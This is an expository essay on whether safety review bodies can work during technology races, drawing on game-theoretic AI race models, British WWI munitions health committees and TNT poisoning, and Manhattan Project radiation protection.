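# Can Safety Review Capacity Be Built During an Intense Technology Race?

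## What safety review is and why a race strains it

Safety review means examining a hazardous activity and deciding whether it may proceed and on what conditions. A drug regulator does this when it reads trial results before a medicine goes on sale, and a factory inspector does it when checking the air in a paint shop. Groups that do this work are called safety review bodies, and most of the well-known ones grew over decades, through accidents, statutes and professional training.

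Developers do not always leave that much time. In a race they work under pressure to finish before a rival, an enemy or a deadline. Some races become crash programmes, which are projects given exceptional money and priority and ordered to finish as fast as possible. Governments had to find ways to check dangerous work under this pressure in both world wars and the Cold War, and they now face the same problem with advanced artificial intelligence.

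### The four resources

What a review body can do depends on its review capacity, which has four parts.

The first is skilled people, who are scarce in a crash programme because the project wants to hire them too. The second is a way to measure the hazard, such as an instrument, test or count that separates dangerous conditions from tolerable ones. Developing one takes time even when there is money, because nobody can set a sensible limit for a poison in the air until someone has found out what dose does harm. The third is access to information, including designs, records and the workplace, and secrecy often blocks access to all of these. The fourth is authority, which ranges from a right to give advice to stop authority, the power to halt or refuse work on safety grounds without the consent of the people doing it.

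Having plenty of one resource does not make up for lacking another. An inspector who can close a plant but cannot detect the gas in it can only guess when to close it. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, made this point in terms of control engineering: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." His checklist for anyone who controls a hazard covers their objectives, the information that reaches them, their competence and their commitment to safety, which is close to the four resources.

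The value of a safety review depends partly on whether the reviewer is independent, meaning that the people under review do not control the reviewer's pay, promotion or findings.

### A model of the pressure

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the simplest account of what a race does to safety. Its model was designed with AI in mind but is meant to apply to other technology races too. Each team has a capability, c, and picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

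Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. If the stronger team picks s = 0.4 and the weaker picks s = 0.2, they score 0.2 and 0.3. The weaker team wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. If both must work at s = 0.8, their scores drop to −0.2 and −0.3. Only the order of the scores matters, so the stronger team wins, and the chance of disaster is 20%.

The first pair of choices is only an illustration. To find what self-interested teams would choose, Armstrong and colleagues give each team a payoff of 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e for a rival's success, where e is the enmity between them. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.2. To overtake, the weaker team would have to lower its safety level below 0.1, which would make winning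 worth at most 0.1. Losing is also worth 0.1 to it, because the leader has a 20% chance of success and the weaker team values that success at 0.5. The weaker team therefore stays behind, and the leader has no reason to reduce safety further. At full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level falls to 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

The stronger team wins this unregulated race, as it does under the 0.8 rule. Cutting corners only raises the chance of disaster, from 20% to 90%. But the teams cannot easily keep to 0.8 on their own, because if the stronger team does, the weaker team can win by dropping just below 0.7. Someone has to hold both teams to the rule, and must know what level of s a given practice amounts to, see what each team is actually doing, and be able to refuse.

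If a reviewer has power over only the stronger team, the weaker team wins with a safety level a little under 0.7. The chance of disaster is then just over 30%, compared with 90% in the free race. But the team that accepted review has lost. At full enmity, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, that team would have preferred the free race. A government at war is in roughly this position, which explains much of the resistance that reviewers meet.

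### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out several possibilities. Teams might be unsure of each other's capabilities or of how safe they are, might dislike some rivals more than others, and might adjust over time instead of jumping straight to an equilibrium. Later work has added some of these factors, and they change the results in ways that matter to a review body.

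In the original model, knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. With two fully hostile teams, and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when no team knows any capability, even its own, and 67% when every team knows them all. A reviewer could therefore add to the risk by publishing findings that show rivals how close they are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so that the better team usually wins but not always. In this version, it is safer for every team to know all the capabilities than for each to know only its own, except when a small lead nearly decides the race. Teams take fewer risks when they learn they are far apart, and cut corners on safety when they learn they are close.

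*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The paper studies equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. When the risk is low, the only such equilibrium is for the firms to race. At intermediate risk they may race or pace themselves, and at high risk they can only pace themselves. Faster safety progress favours pacing, so review capacity can encourage pacing as well as catch individual dangers. Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond.

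In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that limit and find that two states can each do best by pausing if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough. At some levels of perceived severity, though, each wants to pause only if the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise disputes that racing towards artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most work) is the best choice whatever the other side does.

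These results all concern imaginary players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a race with 338 real people, matched in pairs. A Safe move advanced a player by one step. With an Unsafe move, the player advanced 1.5 steps and earned more immediately, but the move raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that a higher ceiling would make people more careful and that willingness to take risks would explain who played recklessly. Neither prediction held, and people played practically the same way at 60% and 90%.

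Players were more likely to make an Unsafe move if their opponent had made one in the round before. Falling behind also seemed to matter, but that result was less certain because it reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both findings came from looking through the data afterwards. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how they would have behaved without one.

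None of this work includes a reviewer. It treats safety as a single number and harm as a single disaster at the end of the race. In practice, some hazards injure workers long before anyone finishes, and latent hazards cause harm years after exposure, often when the race is over and the project has closed. A team may also not know its own safety level, s, in which case even an honest promise to work at 0.8 means very little.

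### Races against rivals who were not running

A race can start even if only one side believes it is in one. Scientists pressed the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get there first. But the German leadership decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942. Its advisers expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the materials and labour were needed elsewhere. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail (quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues). *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) links mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress to the Manhattan Project's tolerance for risk, including a small chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere.

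The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a similar error. American officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by about 1960, enough to destroy most US bombers on the ground, and the United States hurried to build its own. Estimates of Soviet launchers for mid-1961 ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a document in the State Department's published records. In September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, an intelligence estimate, cut the figure to between 10 and 25. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, remembered the true count as four.

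These mistakes are easier to see now than they were at the time, when the participants could not see into German laboratories or count Soviet missiles. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb was also a bad enough prospect to justify acting even if its probability was modest. And countries sometimes underestimated their rivals. American officials thought the Soviet Union would need about a decade to build a bomb, but it tested one in 1949.

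I̶t̶ ̶

The defence works well for the decisions to start, but less well for what came later. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb programme to deter, but he was the only scientist to resign for that reason. The American missile build-up also carried on after the 1961 estimate. By then each programme had its own money, staff and momentum, so the new facts would not have eased the pressure on a reviewer.

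### How review becomes a formality

Pressure can reduce safety review to symbolic review, in which the review body keeps its office, title and paperwork but does not change decisions or reduce harm.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt the departments and procedures a responsible organisation is supposed to have because they need to look proper to courts, insurers, customers and governments. Safety departments are one of their examples. No Smoking signs are another, since a building needs them to avoid a charge of negligence, "regardless of their enforcement". These structures often get in the way of daily work, so managers decouple the two. They keep the formal structure up for outsiders to see, while staff get things done informally. Inspection might expose the gap, so organisations keep inspections to a minimum or turn them into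 a ceremony. Outsiders often accept an organisation's credentials at face value.

Meyer and Rowan did not test this theory, which they illustrated mostly with schools and hospitals. They also said that the good faith involved is not fraud. Still, the theory fits safety work uncomfortably well, because they expected ceremony to take over where outputs are hard to judge, and the output of a safety department is the absence of accidents. A race makes ceremonial review more tempting, since a review that changes nothing takes the developer almost no time and still reassures everybody.

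Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, described how precautions that once worked can erode. In his model, staff work within three boundaries. The firm goes broke if they cross the first, the workload becomes unbearable if they cross the second, and an accident happens if they cross the third. Managers push away from the first boundary and tired workers drift away from the second, so their small daily adjustments tend to move the work towards the third.

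Backup defences can hide the movement. If a plant has several layers of protection, someone can skip one without visible effect, so the others don't find out and may be skipping theirs too. Rasmussen used the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 as an example. Added equipment had made the ship heavier, passenger numbers and lorry loads were too high, the berth did not suit the ship, and managers were pressing for time. Different people in different places had made these decisions, each for a sensible local reason.

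He was doubtful about two common remedies. If engineers widen the safety margin, people tend to use up the extra room. Safety campaigns do counteract the pressure, but only while someone keeps them going. He put more hope in making the edge of safe operation visible, so that people know how close they are and can practise recovering. That again depends on measuring the hazard.

### Five questions to ask of every case

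An organisation chart cannot distinguish a working review body from a ceremonial one, or from one whose precautions have worn away. Five questions do better:

1. Could the body measure the hazard?
2. Could it see the work as people actually did it?
3. Could it stop the work?
4. Did decisions change because of it?
5. Did harm fall?

The first three questions concern capacity, and a body can fail one of them and still do some good. For example, advisers with no authority to stop work sometimes succeed by persuasion. A veto that nobody used is harder to interpret, because developers may have been careful for fear of it, or they may have known that no one would dare to use it. The fourth question helps because a changed decision usually leaves traces, such as a redesigned part, a missed date or an order to move a building.

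The fifth question is the hardest to answer. Injuries can fall because production slowed, because the dangerous job ended, or because experienced workers replaced new ones, and wartime records seldom allow a clean comparison. Injuries from a latent hazard may not appear for decades, so a body with an excellent record when the race ends can have a terrible one thirty years later.

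## British munitions factories, 1915 to 1918

In May 1915 the British public learned that its army was running short of artillery shells. The scandal helped bring down the Liberal government, and the coalition that followed created a Ministry of Munitions, under David Lloyd George, to increase production. Union leaders had already agreed in March to suspend workshop rules for the rest of the war, and the legal limits on hours lapsed in July. Whiteside, in *Industrial Welfare and Labour Regulation in Britain*, notes that a nominal limit of 67½ hours a week remained, but that overtime and shift work made it unworkable. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, quotes wartime findings that men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week and a few worked more than 100.

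### The committee and its powers

In mid-September 1915 Lloyd George, with the Home Secretary's agreement, appointed the Health of Munition Workers Committee to "consider and advise" on fatigue, hours and anything else that affected munition workers' health and physical efficiency. *Hours, Fatigue, and Health in British Munition Factories* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1917) reprints the committee's papers, including these terms of reference. American defence officials requested the reprint in April 1917, the month the United States entered the war.

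Sir George Newman, medical officer to the Board of Education, chaired the committee. Its scientists and doctors were the physiologists Walter Fletcher and Leonard Hill, the pathologist Arthur Boycott and the physician Sir Thomas Barlow. Samuel Osborn ran an engineering firm in Sheffield, John Clynes was a trade unionist and Labour MP, and May Tennant had been a factory inspector. The other three members, G. Bellhouse, Edgar Collis and Rose Squire, came from the Home Office's factory department, which enforced the safety laws.

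Members could visit factories, question managers and workers, and publish what they found, but they could not order an employer to do anything, including stop work. Most of them had careers outside the Ministry, which gave them some independence, but they reported to a minister whose job was to produce shells.

### Output as the argument

That September, Christopher Addison of the Ministry reminded one member that the committee existed to secure "an improved output of munitions of war" (*Industrial Fatigue and the Productive Body*). Anyone arguing for rest therefore had to argue that it would increase output.

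The committee's first memorandum, in November 1915, called continuous work, except for short periods, "a profound mistake" that "does not pay", and urged factories to keep Sunday free. The evidence was thin. Many employers said that seven days' labour produced only six days' output, and one firm had some figures. After it cut the scheduled week from 78½ hours to 65½, its men actually worked 60 hours a week instead of 59½, because they lost less time.

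The committee also noticed that competition made it hard for one employer to cut hours alone, so the government might have to restrict hours at every factory under its control at once. Armstrong and colleagues later included the same difficulty in their model of a race.

Hardly any of the committee's witnesses could point to exact data on fatigue, according to *Industrial Efficiency and Fatigue* (1917), so the committee had to do its own research to get better evidence. Its most energetic researcher was Horace Vernon, an Oxford physiologist who had volunteered in a Birmingham munitions factory during a university vacation and worked a nominal week of 74½ hours there.

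In August 1916, Vernon reported on 100 women who stood at lathes all day cutting aluminium fuse bodies. In the six weeks before Christmas 1915, they averaged 68.2 hours of work a week. Managers later shortened the schedule, and the women averaged 59.7 hours a week over eight weeks in the spring. Their hourly output was 23% higher than before Christmas, and their weekly output was 8% higher.

Vernon checked the obvious alternative explanations for the improvement. The tools, machines and alloy had not changed, and women with five months' experience improved only slightly more than those with six weeks'. He also had something close to a control group from the previous summer, when 17 of the women worked shorter hours than 14 others for a few weeks. The 17 produced 18% more per hour. The difference disappeared when both groups went back to the same long hours.

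The 8% gain is uncertain because Vernon's weekly averages left out any week in which a woman worked fewer than 45 hours, which he attributed to sickness. These short weeks, together with weeks of complete absence, rose from about 6% of the total before Christmas to nearly 18% in the spring. Including them lowers the average to roughly 65 hours a week before Christmas and 53 in the spring. At Vernon's hourly rates, the women would then have made about as many fuse bodies per week in the spring as before Christmas, in far fewer hours. Sickness also rose over the same months among women in light, seated jobs, though from a much lower level, so the season may have contributed to the increase.

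Shorter hours did not raise output in every job. Seventeen youths worked semi-automatic machines that left them idle most of the time, and when their week was cut from 75.6 hours to 59.4, their output fell by 15%. The best length for the working week depended on how heavy the work was. For men, the committee estimated it at 56 hours or less for very heavy work, about 60 for moderately heavy work and about 64 for light work.

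Pencavel reanalysed 122 weekly observations that Vernon had collected from four groups of workers. Up to 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. A 70-hour week produced little more than a 56-hour week. For a given number of hours, working on Sunday reduced output by about 10%. The data support the committee on both points, although the data set is small and may understate the damage from long hours because people who fell ill dropped out of it.

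The argument from output had a weakness, though. The committee defined fatigue as a reduced capacity for work and regarded output as the most direct test of it, so someone who felt exhausted but kept up the pace did not count as fatigued. Vernon wrote that if health and efficiency held up, the committee would not object in principle to any number of hours, "however long". The committee would also have had a much weaker case against a hazard that injured workers without slowing production.

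### What the factories adopted

In January 1916 the committee recommended a maximum of 65 to 67 hours a week for men, including overtime, and 60 for women. The Home Office put these limits into a general order that September. *Manual Work, Technology, and Industrial Health, 1918-39* (McIvor, 1987) reports that the government also adopted the advice to end Sunday work.

Practice changed more slowly. A survey of eight armaments factories in the first half of 1916 found that more than a third of the men aged 41 and over were still working 70 to 100 hours a week. In July, Addison told the House of Commons that three eight-hour shifts were generally better for health than two twelve-hour shifts, but that shortages of labour and housing often ruled out the three-shift system (Hansard, 1916). Pencavel also cites a complaint in the *Woman Worker* that, before the Battle of the Somme, the Ministry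 had let a Vickers factory and a state-owned factory switch from eight-hour to twelve-hour shifts. The pressure of the war could evidently still override the advice. By April 1918 the committee thought that even its 1916 limits were too high.

The Ministry had more to offer employers on canteens and welfare. Seebohm Rowntree, who had been labour manager at his father's cocoa works, ran its welfare department, which sent inspectors to show managers the committee's reports. Employers could set the cost of improvements and the salaries of welfare supervisors against the wartime tax on excess profits. The supervisors looked after medical standards and working conditions. Factory canteens spread with help from the board that controlled the liquor trade, and every state-owned munitions factory appointed supervisors, though private firms could be harder to persuade.

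According to Whiteside, the supervisors also handled discipline, and the chief aim was to keep newly recruited women and young people in their jobs, because training replacements was expensive. Historians still argue over how far the committee changed factory life. But it was more than symbolic, since it obtained the September order and the supervisors although it had no power to compel anyone.

### TNT poisoning

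TNT, the explosive that workers packed into shells, could destroy the liver. Workers with this damage developed toxic jaundice, a yellowing of the skin, and many of them died. TNT could also cause aplastic anaemia, in which the body stops making enough blood cells. Exposure was greatest in the filling factories, where large numbers of women worked.

Thomas Legge, the Home Office's medical inspector of factories, identified the problem before the committee existed. In February 1915 he attended the post-mortem of a man who had died after making TNT. He then looked for similar cases and by that summer had found 46, two of them fatal. The Home Office responded by making toxic jaundice a notifiable disease, which meant that every case had to be reported.

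The committee's main contribution was a February 1916 memorandum on industrial diseases, which covered the causes, prevention and treatment of poisoning by TNT, lead, mercury and other substances. The Home Office and the Ministry made the binding rules, which required factory doctors to examine workers regularly and allowed women to work with TNT for more than a fortnight at a time only when necessary.

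On 19 October 1916 an MP asked about two women who had recently died, and the Home Office minister's answer shows how the rules could fail (Hansard, 1916). One woman was a government examiner, not an employee of the firm, and because of a misunderstanding about her position nobody had taken the usual precautions for her. The other worked at a factory whose full-time doctor had too much to do to carry out the full examinations. The minister said that both defects had been fixed, but that manufacturers' processes and the regulations were still changing.

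The same thing happened later in the war, when a woman developed jaundice and died after working on TNT for a continuous fortnight. The Ministry explained that managers had no other work to move her to because the factory was unfinished.

Until late in the war, nobody could be confident that the precautions were the right ones. The Medical Research Committee, a government research body, first investigated fumes and dust. According to the National Archives, volunteers wore respirators while researchers tested their urine for TNT. The respirators made no noticeable difference and hurt so much that many volunteers took them off. The researchers then studied absorption through the skin. At one factory they found that cotton gloves gave very little protection, because sweat helped the powder through the cloth and into the creases of the hands. A male worker rubbed an explosive pellet containing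 TNT into his palms and woke the next morning with a headache, nausea and stomach pains. Two weeks later he did it again, with the same result. The committee published its report at the end of 1917, more than two years after Legge's first cases.

### Why the deaths fell

Ministers gave Parliament figures for three periods, in Hansard (1916) and Hansard (1918):

| Period | TNT poisoning cases | Deaths |
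|---|---|---|
| January to September 1916 | 95 | 28 |
| October to December 1916 | 86 | 23 |
| "Comparison figures" for 1917 | 29 | 4 |

That makes 181 cases and 51 deaths in 1916. The last row almost certainly covers only the final quarter of 1917, since the minister was comparing it with the final quarter of 1916. The official count of toxic jaundice from all causes reached 430 cases and 111 deaths by the end of 1918, of which at least 206 cases and 56 deaths occurred in 1916. That leaves no more than 224 cases and 55 deaths for 1917 and 1918 together. If the row covered the whole of 1917, only 29 of those cases would fall in that year, which would imply a large and otherwise unexplained surge in 1918.

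The minister credited the Ministry's preventive measures, but he made the improvement look larger by comparing against the last quarter of 1916. That quarter was far worse than the previous three, which averaged about 32 cases and nine deaths each. Compared with that average, cases at the end of 1917 had barely fallen, although deaths had more than halved. He also did not say how many people were handling TNT, so nobody can calculate a rate from his figures.

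One rival explanation is a change in aircraft varnish. Workers who brushed the varnish, known as dope, onto wings got toxic jaundice from one of its solvents, tetrachlorethane. *Parliament and the Profession* (1916) reports that the government announced in August 1916 that safe varnishes were replacing the toxic one. The change would have reduced the overall jaundice count, but it cannot explain a fall in the TNT figures.

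The death rate among patients is more suggestive. It fell from 29% in the first nine months of 1916 to 27% in the next three and 14% at the end of 1917. Doctors may have been catching the disease earlier and moving people off TNT, as the rules intended. They may also have been reporting milder cases, and 29 patients are too few to be sure. Changes in the manufacturing process could also have reduced contact with the powder. The findings about skin were published too late to explain much of the improvement, unless factories had heard of them in advance.

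If prevention did work, most of the credit belongs to the people who wrote and applied the TNT rules. The inspectors had long experience of enforcement. Anderson's *Women in the Factory* describes women inspectors taking employers to court well before the war. The committee contributed advice and at least one official, Collis, who took charge of the Ministry's health and welfare section when it was reorganised in 1917, according to *Major Greenwood (1880–1949)*.

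The historians Antonia Ineson and Deborah Thom, cited in *Industrial Fatigue and the Productive Body*, found that the committee colluded with managers to play down the harm from TNT so that shell production would not suffer. The memorandum of February 1916 shows that the committee did not hide the danger altogether, but the charge is plausible because the committee's standing depended on output.

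Protecting workers' health sometimes also helped output. In August 1916 a Ministry official warned the Treasury that fear would make workers harder to recruit, and the Treasury agreed to sick pay of £1 a week for people with TNT poisoning. The two interests coincided partly because TNT, unlike a latent hazard, made workers ill within weeks or months, while the Ministry still needed them.

### Silvertown

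On the evening of 19 January 1917, a fire at the Brunner Mond chemical works in Silvertown, east London, set off about 50 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 73 people and injured more than 400. Most of the workers had already gone home for the night. The government had decided to use part of the works that had stood idle before the war to purify TNT, a process acknowledged to be dangerous in a built-up area.

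The committee had listed high explosives among the risks to workers, but its remit was workers' health and efficiency, which seems not to have included where explosives plants were built. None of the 15 memoranda it had published by April 1917 was about siting. Vernon's method would not have helped either, because a badly sited factory can meet its production targets until it explodes. An explosion at Faversham in Kent had killed 105 people the year before. Together the two accidents killed more people than died in all the notified cases of toxic jaundice from 1916 to 1918.

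### The successor board

The committee disbanded at the end of 1917. Some of its members had been lobbying for a permanent body that could study every industry, and in July 1918 the Medical Research Committee and the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research set up the Industrial Fatigue Research Board, with money from the Home Office. Vernon and several other investigators moved to the board, which had 25 research staff by 1920.

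The board kept the committee's scientific methods but was less involved in decisions. In its first annual report, it explained that it was "not itself concerned with the alteration of existing conditions by legislation or otherwise". It would publish facts and let employers and workers decide what to do with them. It was also careful not to offend the unions, and declined to support Vernon's research into shipyard workers who deliberately held back output.

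The board became the Industrial Health Research Board in 1928 and lasted into the Second World War. In April 1940 an MP asked whether the government would appoint a committee like the one of 1915. The minister replied that the board was still at work and had just issued a special report, according to Hansard (1940).

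## The Manhattan Project's health divisions, 1942 to 1946

The American scientists working towards an atomic bomb set up a health division before most of their dangerous plants existed, whereas Britain's munitions committee began work when the factories were already running.

The Army took charge of the bomb programme, which became the Manhattan Project, in August 1942. The project eventually employed 500,000 to 600,000 people, most of them at three sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium in nuclear reactors, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed and built the bombs. The health work started at a fourth site, the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where physicists ran the world's first reactor in December 1942.

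### Why Chicago hired a radiologist

The people at risk pushed for a health division. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, recalled that his physicists knew how few of the early experimenters with radioactive materials had lived long, and that his physicists were about to handle materials millions of times more active. "What was their own life expectancy?" he wrote, as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Effects of Radiation* (2014).

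They also remembered the radium dial painters, who had put luminous paint on watch dials and licked their brushes to a point, swallowing a little radium each time. Years later, many developed a disease that destroyed the jawbone, and some got bone cancer. Radiation was unusual among latent hazards because it already had well-known victims when the race began.

In spring 1942 Compton created a Health Division to protect the project's workers and, equally, the public. He hired Robert Stone, a radiologist at the University of California in San Francisco, to run it. Stone had treated cancer patients with high-energy X-rays and with neutrons from a cyclotron. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert S. Stone*, Stone filled the division with people he knew. His former colleagues also worked elsewhere in the project. Louis Hempelmann ran the health group at Los Alamos,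 Hymer Friedell became the Army's deputy medical director, and Joseph Hamilton studied plutonium in rats at Berkeley.

Hospital radiologists were good recruits for the health divisions because they knew how to measure a dose, had seen what too much radiation did to patients, and weren't needed to design the bomb. Physicists were harder to keep. Ernest Wollan, a cosmic-ray specialist, led the first group that measured radiation for safety, but he returned to physics research after moving to Oak Ridge.

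The early start gave the division only a limited lead. According to the project's own medical history, which the Manhattan District (1946) compiled for the Army, laboratories and even some plants were already using the materials when medical research began. Information about how poisonous the materials were was "almost non-existent", and treatment for overexposure at first consisted of "vacations, transfusions, and hope".

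### Badges, counters and a new profession

Wollan's group called its work health physics. The name suited a team of mostly physicists and helped hide what they were doing, according to the National Park Service's *Health Physics*. A health physicist measures radiation where people work and designs the rules and equipment that limit exposure. Herbert Parker, a hospital physicist from Seattle, was one of the first three people to hold the title.

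One useful instrument, the pocket ionisation chamber, already existed. It was a pen-sized tube that held an electric charge, which drained away when the chamber was exposed to radiation. Damp air and hard knocks could also drain the charge. Workers wore two chambers, and the health physicists recorded the lower reading each day because faults usually made readings too high.

Wollan and his colleagues invented the film badge, according to *75 years of science and technology*, a history by Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The badge held X-ray film that darkened with exposure, and technicians compared it with film that had received a known dose. People who handled radioactive material could also wear rings with film inside. Technicians carried detectors weighing up to 20 pounds to survey rooms.

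These devices could not detect plutonium inside the body. Plutonium gives off alpha particles, which the outer layer of dead skin stops completely, but if someone breathes in plutonium dust, the particles strike living tissue. Technicians tried to detect inhaled plutonium by wiping the inside of workers' noses with damp filter paper and putting the paper in an alpha counter.

Stone looked for a sign in the body that would show how much radiation a person had absorbed, but he never found a good one. White blood cell counts fell after a large dose, but they varied so much from person to person that a low count proved little, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine During the Manhattan Project* (2017). The Army's history, however, called regular blood counts a valuable early warning. Doctors also took fingerprints, because radiation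 damaged the ridges of the skin.

The existing units of measurement were also inadequate. The roentgen measures how strongly X-rays or gamma rays ionise air, but neutrons do several times as much harm to the body for the same amount of ionisation. Parker developed the rem, which accounts for biological damage, so that doses from different kinds of radiation could be added together.

### The tolerance dose

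With these instruments, the divisions could compare a worker's exposure with the highest exposure they would allow, which they called the tolerance dose. This limit was based on the idea that the body could absorb a small amount of radiation every day for years without harm.

The project limited exposure to gamma rays and X-rays to 0.1 roentgen a day, a prewar standard it adopted from the US Bureau of Standards. Some of the other limits were based on weaker evidence. No one had conclusive data on breathing uranium dust, so the Medical Section allowed 150 micrograms per cubic metre of air, the figure the Public Health Service used for lead. The limit for radon gas was a tenth of the level thought to have harmed miners in Czechoslovakia.

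The plutonium limit started from radium. Shortly before the war, a committee of experts had studied the dial painters and agreed that a worker could safely carry 0.1 microgram of radium in the body. Its chairman, Robley Evans, described this as a level at which the members would feel "comfortable if our own wife or daughter were the subject". The quotation comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, or ACHRE, which President Clinton set up in the 1990s to investigate government research on people. Its report traces how the plutonium limit changed:

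| Date | Most plutonium allowed in the body | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 to spring 1945 | 5 micrograms | The radium limit, adjusted for plutonium's weaker radiation |
| From spring 1945 | 1 microgram | Animal tests showing that plutonium settled in the part of bone most involved in growth |
| September 1949 (proposed) | 0.1 microgram | Animal tests suggesting that plutonium could be up to 15 times as toxic as radium |
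| January 1950 | 0.5 microgram | A new calculation, made after Los Alamos objected |

The first figure is 50 times the radium limit because plutonium gives off much less energy than the same weight of radium. This comparison would have been sound if the two elements behaved alike in the body, but the animal tests showed that they did not.

Wright Langham, the chemist in charge of plutonium analysis at Los Alamos, gave two reasons for supporting the cut to 1 microgram. With the lower limit, "the medico-legal aspect will have been taken care of", and, more importantly, there would be only a small chance of poisoning someone if plutonium proved more harmful than expected. In 1950, however, he argued that the proposed limit of 0.1 micrograms was "unnecessarily low" and could add millions of dollars to the cost of new buildings. He also had scientific objections, including one based on a new analysis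 of the dial painters. Five scientists met in Washington, without keeping minutes, and settled on 0.5 micrograms.

The limits became stricter twice in response to new evidence. But a small group inside the programme set them in private, and some of its members also had to think about production.

The daily limit for gamma rays also changed. In 1949, a new standard of 0.3 roentgen a week cut it by about half, according to *Maximum Permissible Dose*.

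### Groves and the second medical section

Stone's division depended on the Army for money and permission to do research. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, became impatient with scientists who wanted to define and guard against hazards that still seemed abstract, because he feared they would delay the bomb. In spring 1943 he created a separate Medical Section under military control, with authority over Stone's division. Its head was Stafford Warren, a radiologist from the University of Rochester who had worked with the Eastman company and understood industrial production. Warren also became Groves's personal physician.

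The Medical Section's stated purpose was to speed the project's progress by protecting its employees' health. The British committee had much the same brief, which led to similar priorities. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Safety* (2014), Warren thought that "normal industrial practices were good enough" and that special standards should wait for proof of prompt, clear-cut biological harm. That test would have caught TNT poisoning, which appeared within weeks or months, but not the dial painters' illnesses, which took longer to appear.

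Stone and Warren clashed over military control and over whether to focus on wartime needs or on studying long-term effects. Stone kept much of his authority. His associates continued to supervise health at Chicago, at the plutonium laboratory in Oak Ridge and at Hanford, while Warren checked that their work was appropriate.

Warren's industrial medicine staff recommended medical examinations and measurements, studied the results and judged whether a process needed to change. Their recommendations went through the Army engineers who ran each area, and the Army's history does not describe the staff as having any general power to stop work. The staff closely supervised operations whose costs the government paid in full, but generally made only casual visits to contractors doing their usual kind of work.

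### Hanford and Los Alamos

Parker helped set up the safety programme at Oak Ridge in 1943 and went to Hanford in 1944, the year the first large reactor there started up, so he arrived with experience from a smaller version of the same process. At Hanford he founded a Health Instruments Section, which wrote procedures for the site and monitored it.

The rules covered daily work. Everybody in the reactor and plutonium operations had to wear two pocket chambers and a film badge. Before maintenance crews entered a hazardous area, someone surveyed the radiation and analysed the job. Managers rotated people out of the areas with the strongest radiation. Technicians monitored the air and cooling water, and occasionally checked the cafeterias and laundry. A Special Hazard Committee linked the medical staff with operations.

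The reactor's designers took their own precautions. If the control rods failed to drop, operators could flood the reactor with a boron solution that would stop the reaction but probably ruin the reactor permanently. Even in a crash programme, they were prepared to lose a reactor to prevent an accident. They also had a production reason to be careful, because a runaway reactor would make no plutonium.

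Hanford's medical staff were not independent of management. Their chief, W. D. Norwood, reported to the assistant plant manager of DuPont, the chemical company that ran the site. Yet monitoring changed how people worked there. This suggests that reviewers can be effective without independence when management is familiar with the hazard, the instruments work and the job follows a routine.

Work at Los Alamos was less routine. Its scientists were inventing a weapon, so their tasks and materials kept changing. The laboratory relied on Chicago for radiation detectors, and by 1944 it was so short of them that it started to develop its own. Richard Watts, of the laboratory's electronics group, led the work. One of his portable detectors, the "Pee Wee," weighed only 19 pounds.

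Better detectors would not have prevented the two most famous deaths at Los Alamos, which were caused by criticality accidents. A criticality accident is an unintended chain reaction, and it can deliver a fatal dose of radiation almost at once. A chain reaction begins if enough plutonium comes together, or if surrounding material reflects enough neutrons back into it. Los Alamos physicists had to find out how close they could get to starting one, and they did these experiments by hand.

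On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core when he dropped one onto it. He died 25 days later. The following May, Louis Slotin was lowering a hollow half-sphere of beryllium over the same core, using a screwdriver to keep a small gap open. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. *Radiation Doses in the Pajarito Accident of May 21, 1946* presents the laboratory's calculations of the doses received by people in the room. The laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand.

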